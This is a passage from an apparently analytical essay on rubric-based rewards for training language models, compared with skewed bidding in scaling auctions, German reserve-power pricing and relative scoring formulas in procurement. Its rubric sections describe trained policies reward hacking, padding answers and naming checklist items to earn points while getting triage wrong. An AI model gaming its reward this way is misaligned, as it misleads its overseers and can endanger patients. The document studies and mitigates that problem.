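The study's explanation resembles the earlier point that effort goes where points are easy to earn. Correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care (triage) may earn no more points than reminding the patient to drink water. A language model can easily add the reminder, but triage requires clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong.

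A prediction of this account can be checked without training. The study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. It tested three rewards: the weighted sum, the same criteria in groups whose criteria must all be met, and ProRubric, the study's own method, which also rewrites the groups.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
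|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming one item raises the score far more than deleting the key advice lowers it. If the two effects add, an answer that does both would gain about 6 points. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item but does much less to penalize leaving out the advice, which lowers the score by less than 1 point in the verbatim groups and only about 2 under ProRubric.

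### Length, judges, weights and training data

Appropriateness was still only 27.1 after the study halved the limit on response length, which made answers 42% shorter. Length had seemed a likely cause of the low score because the trained policy wrote 11,700 characters on average, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

The choice of judge affects the size of the loss more than its direction. GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained policy 14.4. With a model from the same family as the training judge, the score fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself is an imperfect substitute for a physician. On answers that physicians had also marked, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale up to 1, against 0.65 for the average physician. It did noticeably worse on the criteria about how complex a response should be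 (0.45 against 0.57), which are relevant here.

A KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. At a strength of 0.04, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, close to the untrained model's 26.6. Weaker penalties left appropriateness between 26 and 28.

Better weights didn't help either. The study tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness ended at 25.3. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if the original weights had been equal, the lesser criteria would still have carried about 60% of the positive points. With the weight tripled, a response has to meet only a few more easy criteria to make up for failing a critical one.

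The training data don't seem to be the problem either. When the study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate published answers, without any reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each of those answers was the best of six by rubric score, so picking the best of a few answers by rubric is evidently much safer than optimising a policy against the rubric for hundreds of steps.

### Groups that must hold together

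ProRubric sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns points only if the answer complies with everything in it. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a pitfall means avoiding it, and let $I_k$ be the set of criteria in group $k$. The reward is

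$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in I_k} u_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i\in I_k} |w_i| .$$

A group's product is 0 if any criterion in it fails. Each group carries the combined weight of its criteria, and the group scores are still added up.

To see how the incentive changes, let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy complies with criterion $i$, and assume that the criteria are independent. Under the weighted sum, raising $p_i$ pays at the fixed rate $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ (if all weights are positive). In a group, it pays

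$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\; j\neq i} p_j .$$

Meeting a criterion now raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the answer meets the rest of the criteria in its group. An isolated fact in a group that usually fails adds almost nothing, while meeting the last unmet criterion in a group adds the whole group's weight. This probably also explains why deleting the key advice lowered the edited answers' scores so little. If an answer was going to fail that group anyway, the deletion didn't lower its score.

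Grouping can't penalize faults that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. A typical clause applies when the answer delays urgent care. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training. The judge then reads each description and returns one verdict per group, without computing the product.

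| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

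ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without losing coverage. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them produced most of that gain. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

These results are stronger evidence against adding up scores for single criteria than for scoring groups of criteria all-or-nothing, and the study draws the same conclusion. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one mark from 1 to 10 did as well as ProRubric, and so did groups with partial credit. In the original work on rubric rewards, a single overall mark also gave the best results.

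The study also attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum than its results justify. One variant kept the sum but added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, with the same weight as an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with verbatim grouping. ProRubric reached 43.1 with the same addition. So part of the problem was that the original rubric lacked such a criterion. This is a generous test, though, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

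None of these rewards brought the policy back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because completing another group still raises the reward. The study describes the remaining gap as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out much of what the rubrics require. Plain fine-tuning fits that explanation poorly, because it matched ProRubric on coverage and scored far higher on appropriateness. It did worse elsewhere, however, including a 12-point drop on a science test for the 8B model. Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 also gave a better balance, with coverage of 30.5 and appropriateness of 48.0.

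### Outside medicine

To compare four domains, the study graded 200 answers in each on the same general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained 4B model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
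| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum did no harm by this measure, and the study does not firmly establish why. On dialogue tasks, the loss was small and came mostly from padding, and judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy.

The science results are harder to explain with the theory. The science criteria require substance, such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 edited answers. Appropriateness fell anyway, apparently because the reward still rose with extra material that was correct but unrequested. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so most of the benefit came from rewriting and grouping the criteria. The science rubrics were also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria per question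 instead of about 30. With only four domains, the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

Compensation can be useful. ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards breadth. If a user wants a list of every method in a field, an answer that includes ten methods but misses one is still good.

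### Partial repairs and vetoes

Because ProRubric adds up its groups, a policy can still fail one group and make up the points in another. For example, a rubric might have a triage criterion of weight 10 and eight minor criteria of weight 5 each, for a total weight of 50. Answer 1 gets the triage wrong and meets all eight minor criteria. Answer 2 gets the triage right and meets four of them.

If triage is grouped with two minor criteria and the other six are split into two groups of three, Answer 2 completes only the triage group, which is worth 20. Answer 1 completes the other two groups, worth 15 each. A veto, by contrast, multiplies the weighted sum by 0 if the triage is wrong.

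| Rule | Answer 1 (wrong triage) | Answer 2 (right triage) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Groups that must hold together | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Veto on wrong triage | 0 | 0.6 |

Grouping lowers both rewards by 0.2, so the wrong answer stays ahead by the same margin. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, the advantages would be +1 for Answer 1 and −1 for Answer 2 with or without grouping. Both rules would therefore produce the same update, which would push the policy away from the right triage decision, and only the veto would reverse that update.

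The incentives also differ when the policy is still learning. Suppose it gets triage right 30% of the time and meets each minor criterion 80% of the time. The table shows how fast the expected reward rises with each probability.

| Probability that rises | Weighted sum | Groups | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Minor criterion in the triage group | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Minor criterion in another group | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

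Grouping makes triage somewhat more valuable but nearly doubles the value of minor criteria in the other groups, because those groups are close to complete. Under the veto, an improvement in triage is worth 28 times as much as the same improvement in a minor criterion.

If a group of criteria carries more than half the weight, an answer that completes it always beats one that doesn't. A group with half or less can't guarantee this, and the triage group in the example has 40%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints a rubric for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. In that rubric, the group for recognising an emergency has 59 of 233 points, or 25%. An answer that omits the advice to get urgent care would lose those points, and probably the 20 for communication, which require a closing safety message. It could still score 0.66 from the differential diagnosis and the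 tests. An answer that gets the emergency, the tests and the communication right but fails the differential diagnosis scores only 0.49.

Other attempts to improve the sum can fail to address this problem. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, the judge gives each criterion a continuous score, and the method limits how far an extreme score on one criterion can move the total. But the paper defines the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. Answer 1 meets eight and Answer 2 meets five, so even a perfect ranking by that definition would put Answer 1 first, despite its wrong triage decision.

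Several recent methods use vetoes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) criticizes sums for treating gains as "mutually compensatory", and sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a set of pass-or-fail constraints aimed at reward hacking. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains software agents to act safely, has only a partial veto. Breaking a strict rule brings a penalty score for that dimension, but the dimensions are still averaged, so high scores on others can offset it.

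A veto is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly fails each of them 10% of the time, 41% of faultless answers get a reward of zero. A judge can also wrongly pass a criterion, which lets strong scores on other criteria make up for the failure again. If a lenient judge passed Answer 1's wrong triage decision, the veto would have no effect and the answer would get the full reward of 1. On about 45% of all the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the answer of the policy trained with the weighted sum but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it, compared with 27.5% for the untrained model.

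Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that strict conditions can do worse than none. They looked at criteria that make sense only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence, for example, if its facts are wrong. Removing the dependent credit completely whenever the judge failed the prerequisite gave an average score of 64.0 on three benchmarks, below the 66.4 of a plain weighted sum. A softer version scored 72.6. It multiplies the dependent credit by

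$$\hat q + (1-\hat q)\lambda,$$

where $\hat q$ is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. For a strong prerequisite, $\lambda$ is 0.2. If the estimated probability is 70%, the answer keeps 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 76% of the credit.

The benchmarks are also rubrics, so these scores are closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness. In blind comparisons, people preferred the soft version's answers to the plain sum's in 73% of the cases that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would call them correct. The method also affects only credit that depends on the failed criterion, so Answer 1 might keep most of its minor points.

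However, the same softening could apply to a veto on the whole reward. Answer 2 stays ahead as long as a wrong triage decision leaves Answer 1 with less than 75% of its points, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is Answer 2's score. Halving the reward would leave Answer 1 with 0.4. If the judge failed Answer 2's triage by mistake under that penalty, Answer 2 would lose its triage points and half of the remaining 0.4, leaving it with 0.2 rather than nothing.

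## How bidders shift prices between the parts of a bid

A road agency rarely knows exactly how much asphalt, guardrail or excavation a job will need. Many agencies therefore ask each firm for a price per unit of every item. The agency multiplies these prices by its estimates of the quantities, and the firm with the lowest total bid wins. But the agency pays the winner for the quantities the job actually uses. Economists call this a scaling auction. A firm that can predict where the estimates are wrong can raise what it is paid without changing its total bid.

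### Estimated and actual quantities

Suppose the agency estimates that a job needs 100 units of each of two items, but the job ends up using 150 of the first and 80 of the second. Every unit costs the firm €10, so its total cost is €2,300.

| Unit prices | Score (lowest wins) | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 and €10 | 2,000 | €2,300 | €0 |
| €19 and €1 | 2,000 | €2,930 | €630 |
| €20 and €0 | 2,000 | €3,000 | €700 |

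The score is $\sum_i b_i e_i$ and the payment is $\sum_i b_i a_i$, where $b_i$ is the unit price of item $i$, $e_i$ is its estimated quantity and $a_i$ is its actual quantity. Moving €1 from the second unit price to the first leaves the score unchanged and adds 150 − 80 = €70 to the payment. A firm that cares only about expected profit would charge only for the item with the highest expected ratio of $a_i$ to $e_i$. A bid that moves price between items to raise the expected payment without changing the score is called a skewed bid. The agency gets the same work in all three rows of the table.

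How much the agency loses depends on what the other firms know. If only one firm foresees the quantities and its rivals charge €10 a unit for both items, that firm can win with a score just below 2,000 and make a profit of almost €700. If two equally efficient firms foresee them, they undercut each other until they charge about €15.33 a unit for the first item and nothing for the second. The score falls to 1,533, and the agency pays €2,300, which is what the work costs the winner.

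A firm with better information can also beat a firm with lower costs. An informed firm with unit costs of €12 breaks even at a score of 1,840, so it can underbid an uninformed firm with unit costs of €10.

Skewing is risky, however. If the job uses 80 units of the first item and 150 of the second, a firm that charged €19 and €1 loses €630. A firm that charged €10 for both breaks even whatever the quantities.

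### Timber, bridges and roads

The US Forest Service sells timber in a similar way, except that the highest bid wins. It estimates how much of each species stands on a tract, firms bid a price per species, and the winner pays for what it cuts. A firm therefore gains by bidding high on a species that the Service has overestimated. For example, the Service might estimate equal amounts of fir and hemlock when a firm's own survey suggests 60% fir. A bid of $100 for each species and a bid of $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock both average $100 per unit under the Service's estimate, but the firm expects to pay only $90 per unit under the second.

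Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, compared bids with the timber that winners later cut in 697 auctions in Oregon and Washington. The winner had skewed its bid in the profitable direction in 58% of them. When the Forest Service's estimate of the species shares was off by more than 2.5 percentage points, 233 winners had a sizeable skew in the profitable direction and 138 had one in the unprofitable direction. When the estimate was more accurate, the split was 87 to 82. Bidders evidently had some information that the Service lacked, but they were often wrong.

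Bidders returned most of the gain to the Service by bidding higher. An error of 5 percentage points in the estimated shares widened the gap between the winning bid and the payment by about $4 per thousand board feet, but it also raised the winning bid by about $3.20. The Service's net loss was about $0.76, compared with an average winning bid of $125. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no loss or a loss of more than $3.

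Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019, published 2023), in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, found similar behaviour in contracts for bridge maintenance in Massachusetts. Relative to the agency's cost estimates, firms bid high on items that later overran and low on items that fell short. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, they report that the pattern was strongest among the winners.

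Prices near zero were rare in Massachusetts, although they would maximise expected profit on most items. Risk is a better explanation for this than fear of rejection, because firms also charged less for items whose quantities were hard to predict. The agency reserves the right to reject heavily skewed bids but has never successfully done so, even though most bids violate the condition that should trigger rejection.

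An agency could eliminate skewing by asking for a single price for the whole job. The firm would then cover every overrun and charge for that risk. Microeconomic Insights reports simulations in which switching to lump sums raises the agency's spending by 42% on the median contract. The increase would be 96% if the same firms kept bidding, but the less competitive ones tend to drop out. Allowing firms to renegotiate the lump sum afterwards reduces the increase to between 8.5% and 14%, depending on the firms' bargaining power.

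A possible objection is that firms can cause overruns on the items for which they charge most. To test this, Bolotnyy and Vasserman assumed that firms had chosen every profitable overrun deliberately. The extra cost of lump sums shrank by only about 30%. The finding that lump sums cost more therefore looks more secure than the estimate of how much more, which depends on a model of how firms handle risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolotnyy and Vasserman put the median increase at 85%.

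Skewing seems to have been more expensive in Vermont than in the timber sales. Jung, Lamarche and colleagues (2019) examined 846 bids on 312 state construction projects from 2004 to 2009 and estimated firms' markups over cost for each item. Markups were 10% to 17% higher at the median on items whose quantities rose after the award, and firms lowered their markups on items whose quantities stayed the same. They conclude that skewing raised the state's costs significantly. Weaker competition may be one reason for the difference, since Vermont received fewer than three bids per project and the timber sales attracted six bidders on average.

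Some buyers limit skewing but still use unit prices. Under a 1993 rule, if a firm's average bid for timber is 1.5 times the average reserve price, its bid for any one species can't exceed three times the reserve price for that species. In 2017, Massachusetts officials proposed a minimum price for each item but failed to get it adopted after bidders protested.

### A price that did not count

German electricity suppliers had an even better opportunity for skewing, because one of their two prices didn't affect who won the contracts. Grid operators pay power plants to stand by in case supply and demand diverge. Each supplier bid a capacity price for keeping its plant ready and an energy price for any power it then delivered. Under the old procedure, which the German energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) describes in *The balancing energy market has started*, the operators awarded contracts to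 the suppliers with the lowest capacity prices. When they needed power, they called on these suppliers in turn, starting with the lowest energy price, and paid each what it had bid.

A supplier could therefore win with a capacity price near zero and ask for almost any energy price. A high energy price only moved it to the back of the queue for activation. On 17 October 2017, the operators needed reserves from the back of the queue. They had awarded contracts for 548 megawatts at an energy price of €77,777 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and they activated 230 megawatts of this for two quarter-hours. The suppliers earned €8,944,355 for 115 MWh, according to *Kosten und Marktentwicklung bei der Regelenergie* (Bundesregierung, 2019), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question. That was 89% of what the operators spent on activating reserves that day. The traders and power suppliers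 whose forecasts had been wrong had to pay for it, at more than €20,000 per MWh.

The federal cartel office saw no grounds for a formal case. It reasoned that the award rule directly created the incentive for such bids, and that this incentive applied to small suppliers as much as to large ones. A separate investigation into possible market manipulation was still under way in February 2019.

The regulator first limited energy prices to €9,999 per MWh in January 2018, as Edel and Schemm (2018) note in *Einfluss von Preisspitzen im Regelenergiemarkt auf die Risikovorsorge von Stromvertrieben*. It then changed the scoring rule. Under the mixed-price rule, in regular use from October 2018, operators ranked bids by

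$$V = p_C + f\,p_E ,$$

where $p_C$ is the capacity price, $p_E$ is the energy price and $f$ is the average probability of activation over the previous four quarters.

Suppliers responded at once. For one type of reserve that covers shortages within minutes, the average energy price fell from €1,342 per MWh in September to €84 in the second half of October, while the average capacity price rose from €1.69 to €24.43 per MW. The government welcomed the shift because it protected traders from extreme prices.

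The factor $f$ works like the quantity estimate in a road tender, and it was wrong for almost every bid. Suppose $f$ is 5%, but operators call on the supplier at the front of the queue 40% of the time and the one at the back 0.1%. For the supplier at the front, an extra €1 on the energy price adds €0.05 to the score and €0.40 to expected revenue. It gains by charging less for capacity and more for energy, as long as it keeps its place in the queue. The supplier at the back gains by doing the opposite. The Monopolkommission's *Wettbewerb mit neuer Energie* (2019), a report by the government's advisers on competition, criticised the rule for this reason.

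In theory, the mixed-price rule should have made no lasting difference. The theory assumes that suppliers can move freely between this market and the ordinary electricity market, and that every winner receives the marginal supplier's price. The capacity price must then exactly cover what the costliest winner loses by keeping its plant running, because a higher price would attract more suppliers. Adding the energy price to the score doesn't change this condition, and one can prove that the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium under the new rule.

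The proof doesn't fit the German market exactly, because operators there paid each winner its own bid. But it suggests that the fall in energy prices may have been temporary. Suppliers could have adjusted to the new rule without expecting their rivals to adjust too. A court in Düsseldorf annulled the rule in July 2019, too early to tell whether the fall would have lasted.

Since November 2020, suppliers have bid for capacity and energy in two separate auctions. Those that win capacity contracts must take part in the energy auction, and any other approved supplier may join. A supplier that asks for €77,777 can now lose the work to one without a capacity contract. The Monopolkommission had recommended such a market to put pressure on energy prices. That pressure depends on suppliers without capacity contracts taking part, and very few did at first.

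### Weights as prices

Firms may skew their bids to reduce risk, as well as to exploit the buyer's mistakes. *Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) shows that they may do so even if the buyer's estimates are right on average and no firm has better information.

Suppose a job always uses 100 units of one item and either 50 or 150 units of another, with equal probability. The agency correctly estimates an average of 100 units for each. Each unit costs the firm €10, on top of €1,000 in fixed costs, such as bringing equipment to the site.

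| Unit prices | Score | Profit if 50 units are needed | Profit if 150 units are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 and €15 | 3,000 | −€250 | €250 |
| €20 and €10 | 3,000 | €0 | €0 |

The skewed bid recovers all the fixed costs from the predictable item, so the firm's profit no longer depends on the other item. The agency pays €3,000 on average in both cases. If the agency required even prices, a firm that dislikes risk would charge it more than €3,000 to make up for the risk.

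Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora explain how a firm chooses its unit prices by treating the weights, which are the estimated quantities, as prices in a shop. Adding €1 to an item's unit price lowers the firm's score by $e_i$ points but brings in income that depends on how much of the item the job uses. The firm looks for the unit prices that give it the security and profit it needs while losing the fewest points. If the weight on an item rises, firms charge less for it.

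In their model, competition leaves each firm equally well off whatever weights the buyer chooses, so any saving from better weights goes to the buyer. The buyer's expected payment is lowest when the weights are proportional to the expected quantities. With those weights, a firm that minimises its score also minimises what the buyer expects to pay. They conclude that buyers should allow skewing.

The argument assumes that firms differ only in their fixed costs, share the same beliefs about quantities and can't influence the quantities used. It still holds if all the firms know more than the buyer, but it doesn't cover a firm that knows more than its rivals, as in the first example, where the buyer lost almost €700. The evidence from Massachusetts suggests that firms act on both motives, since they charged more for items that would overrun and less for items that were hard to predict.

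In the same model, a lump sum shares risk better than unit prices when the costs that vary with quantity are small compared with fixed costs. Combining the two works better than either alone. If firms can ask for an upfront payment as well as unit prices, the firm in the example can charge €1,000 upfront and €10 per unit, which leaves it with no risk and no reason to skew its prices.

### Fixed weights in a rubric

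A rubric's weights resemble the agency's quantity estimates. Somebody sets them before seeing the answers, and they may not match what matters in a particular answer. A rubric reward has no price, though, so a policy can't submit a skewed bid in the strict sense.

The bicarbonate rubric gives 3 points for showing the calculation step by step, but no fixed weight is right for both safe and dangerous answers. The calculation is useful in an answer that recommends a safe starting dose. If Answer 2 recommended giving the full 780 mEq in the first four hours, adding the calculation would raise its reward from 0.41 to 0.55, although it would mainly make a dangerous dose more convincing.

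A contractor needs to know where the estimate is wrong, because it profits from the difference between the estimated and the actual quantity. A wrong rubric weight, however, can misdirect a policy even if nobody has noticed the error, because the policy's reward consists only of points.

For the same reason, the German case has only a loose parallel in rubric rewards. Suppliers raised the unscored energy price because they could collect it. A policy gains nothing from an attribute that the rubric leaves out, unless that attribute helps it earn points elsewhere, as length can when a longer answer meets more criteria.

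The parallel with wrong estimates has so far been argued but not measured. The results also suggest that adjusting the weights achieves little. In the medical experiments described earlier, tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't make the answers more appropriate. But each criterion's weight was still the same for every answer to a question, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the weight depended on the rest of the answer.

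The defence of skewing doesn't apply to rubrics. A contractor that reduces its risk by skewing can accept a lower price, which saves the buyer money. A policy has no costs to recover and can't lose money on an answer, so it charges no risk premium. Shifting effort from triage to reminding patients to drink water doesn't reduce anyone's risk.

Training with rubric rewards also lacks two limits on skewed bidding. Contractors avoid extreme prices because their predictions may be wrong, but ordinary GRPO doesn't penalize risk. In timber auctions, competition between bidders returned most of the gains from skewed bids to the Forest Service. Answers in a GRPO group are also scored against each other, but the user doesn't get a lower price when an answer wins on easy points.

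### Inferring quality from the verdicts

One response to doubtful weights is to stop using them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which estimates an answer's quality from the criteria it meets and uses the estimate as the reward. RRT is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing and which estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Other methods keep the weighted sum but adjust each criterion's weight by how much a group's answers differ on it.

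RRT assigns each criterion a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

$$P(v_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the question and the criterion, and the method updates the network with new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable quality given all the verdicts:

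$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \log P(v_j \mid z) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The last term represents the assumption that quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

An example with three criteria shows how this differs from a sum. The criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and every discrimination and $\sigma$ is 1. Three answers that each meet two criteria would tie under equal weights.

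| Criterion the answer fails | Share of criteria met | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Hard | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Failing the easy criterion lowers the estimate most because a good answer would rarely fail it.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with RRT and with ordinary GRPO on a weighted sum. Averaged over four data sets, the model trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria. In medicine and science, the gains were between 2.8 and 5.6 points on all but the easiest criteria. With two other models, the average differences were only −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so chance may account for some of the improvement. The clearer benefit is that the judge has fewer criteria to check. RRT came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric when it chose the most informative half of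 the criteria for the judge.

None of this shows that RRT reduces gaming, because the scores count criteria met, and the medical experiments showed that such a score can rise while answers become less appropriate. RRT also corrects a different error from the one in the bicarbonate example. It estimates how informative a verdict is about overall quality, which can differ greatly from how much the criterion matters to the user.

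Suppose the hard criterion in the table is triage and the easy one is a reminder to drink water. RRT then scores the answer with the wrong triage decision at 0.34 and the answer that omits only the reminder at 0.25. A weighted sum with more weight on triage would rank them correctly. RRT could also do so by learning a high discrimination for triage, but only if answers that get triage right also tend to do well on the other criteria.

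RRT can also be gamed because it assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. If a confident style persuades the judge to pass an answer on many criteria, RRT will infer that the answer is good. Padding can still raise the reward too, because meeting one more criterion always does so if nothing else changes.

Yazdani and colleagues came closest to testing this weakness when they deliberately corrupted verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts. When the errors affected particular criteria, a version of RRT fitted to each rubric did better than a plain count of criteria met. When the judge was more lenient toward longer answers, which a policy could exploit by writing more, the plain count did better by about one percentage point.

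In the actual training runs, the typical answer from RRT was 11% to 48% shorter than the typical answer from ordinary GRPO, depending on the model. The shorter answers may contain less padding, but they can still get the triage wrong.

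## Price formulas that depend on the other bids

The town in the school-cleaning example awards one point for every €1,000 that a bid is below €140,000. This is an absolute formula, because a firm's price points depend only on its own price. Under a relative formula, they also depend on what the other firms bid. The version that public-sector lawyers in Britain see most often, according to Denfield, in *Goldilocks and the three problems*, is

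$$\text{price points} = W\,\frac{p_{\min}}{p},$$

where $W$ is the number of points available for price, $p$ is the firm's own price and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price that any firm offers. The cheapest bid gets all the points, and a bid twice as expensive gets half of them.

### A losing bid that changes the winner

Suppose price and quality carry 50 points each. Firm A beats Firm B by 80 points to 77.7. Then Firm C enters with a very low price and almost no quality. C comes last, but B now beats A.

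| Firm | Price (€1,000) | Quality points | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 80 | 65 |
| B | 140 | 42 | 77.7 | 67 |
| C | 70 | 5 | – | 55 |

A is cheaper than B, so it leads on price by

$$50\,p_{\min}\left(\frac{1}{100}-\frac{1}{140}\right) \approx 0.143\,p_{\min}$$

points. B leads by 12 points on quality. A's lead on price is 14.3 points when the lowest price is 100 but only 10 when it is 70. Any lowest price below 84 puts B ahead of A. Price still carries 50 points on paper, but C's bid makes it count for less between the other two.

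B could therefore gain by asking a friendly firm to submit C's bid. The firm wouldn't need to know A's exact price, because a lower minimum always helps the more expensive of two other bids. But it would have to avoid bidding below about 36, because A and B would then lose so many price points that C would win and have to do the work.

Other relative formulas favour different firms. Telgen and Schotanus give an example in *The Effects of Full Transparency in Supplier Selection* that awards $75 - 35\,p/p_{\min}$ points for price, so a lower minimum price widens the gap in points between two bids. A supplier charging €4,200 loses to one that charges €4,500 but has 3 more quality points. If a third firm with very low quality bids less than €3,500, the €4,200 supplier wins instead.

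When the formula uses the highest price, a firm can submit a sham bid so high that it has no risk of winning. In one of Denfield's examples, the price scores of five bids between £250 and £410 differ by up to 19.5 points. After a sixth firm bids £5,000, those scores differ by at most 1.6 points, so price hardly affects the choice among the five.

Chen (2008), as summarised by Stilger and colleagues, objected to relative formulas because a third bid can change the ranking of two others, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pacini (2012), whom they also cite, found that bidders can manipulate some common relative formulas, which may turn a competitive tender into a collusive one.

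A relative formula that Stilger and colleagues adapted from Chen's work avoids this weakness. In this example, it gives $50\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 (p/p_{\min})\right)$ points for price, and A beats B by 0.14 points with or without C. The lowest price adds the same amount to both scores, so it does not affect the difference between them.

### How often rankings reverse

Stilger and colleagues collected 38 formulas, of which 24 are relative and 14 absolute. They applied the 27 formulas that needed no extra information to their 382 Dutch tenders. Pairs of formulas chose the same winner in 62% to 100% of the tenders. In 33% of the tenders, the lowest-price ratio chose a different winner from a formula that divides price by a power of quality, and the ratio's winner was always the cheaper bid. These comparisons keep the bids fixed, although firms would probably have bid differently under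 another formula.

They then tested 22 relative formulas on the 315 tenders with at least three bids. First they removed the winning bid and checked whether the runner-up won. Then they removed a losing bid instead and checked whether the original winner still won. The table shows how often the result changed for four of the formulas.

| How the formula scores price | Winner removed | Losing bid removed |
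|---|---|---|
| Lowest price divided by own price | 1.90% | 0.07% |
| Position between the lowest and highest price | 4.15% | 1.63% |
| Full points up to the average price, fewer above it | 5.43% | 5.41% |
| Distance from the lowest price, with a special rule if that price is far below the next | 10.16% | 1.43% |

The last column seems to count removals rather than tenders, since one tender out of 315 would already be 0.3%. If so, the lowest-price ratio produced one reversal among roughly 1,500 losing bids. It produced six reversals when the winner dropped out.

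Stilger and colleagues conclude that reversals are rarely a practical danger, because buyers seldom remove a bid after announcing the ranking. That is reasonable for accidental reversals, but the test provides little evidence about sham bids, which a firm would price specifically to change the result.

Even an accidental reversal can lead to a lawsuit. A Dutch municipality ranked three suppliers and gave the contract to the first, then rejected that supplier because its product lacked a promised feature. When the municipality reapplied the formula to the other two, the former third-place supplier beat the runner-up. The runner-up sued and lost, then lost again on appeal. The court held that the suppliers had known the method, although the municipality should have explained what it would do if it excluded one of them.

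### Bidding without knowing the score

A relative formula also makes it harder to decide what to offer. For B, one more quality point makes up for a price increase of about €4,000 if the lowest price is 100, but about €5,800 if it is 70. B has to choose its quality before it knows the lowest price, so it can't simply choose the quality that maximises points minus cost, as it could under Che's rule. Telgen and Schotanus argue that relative scoring partly replaces the buyer's preferences with a lottery.

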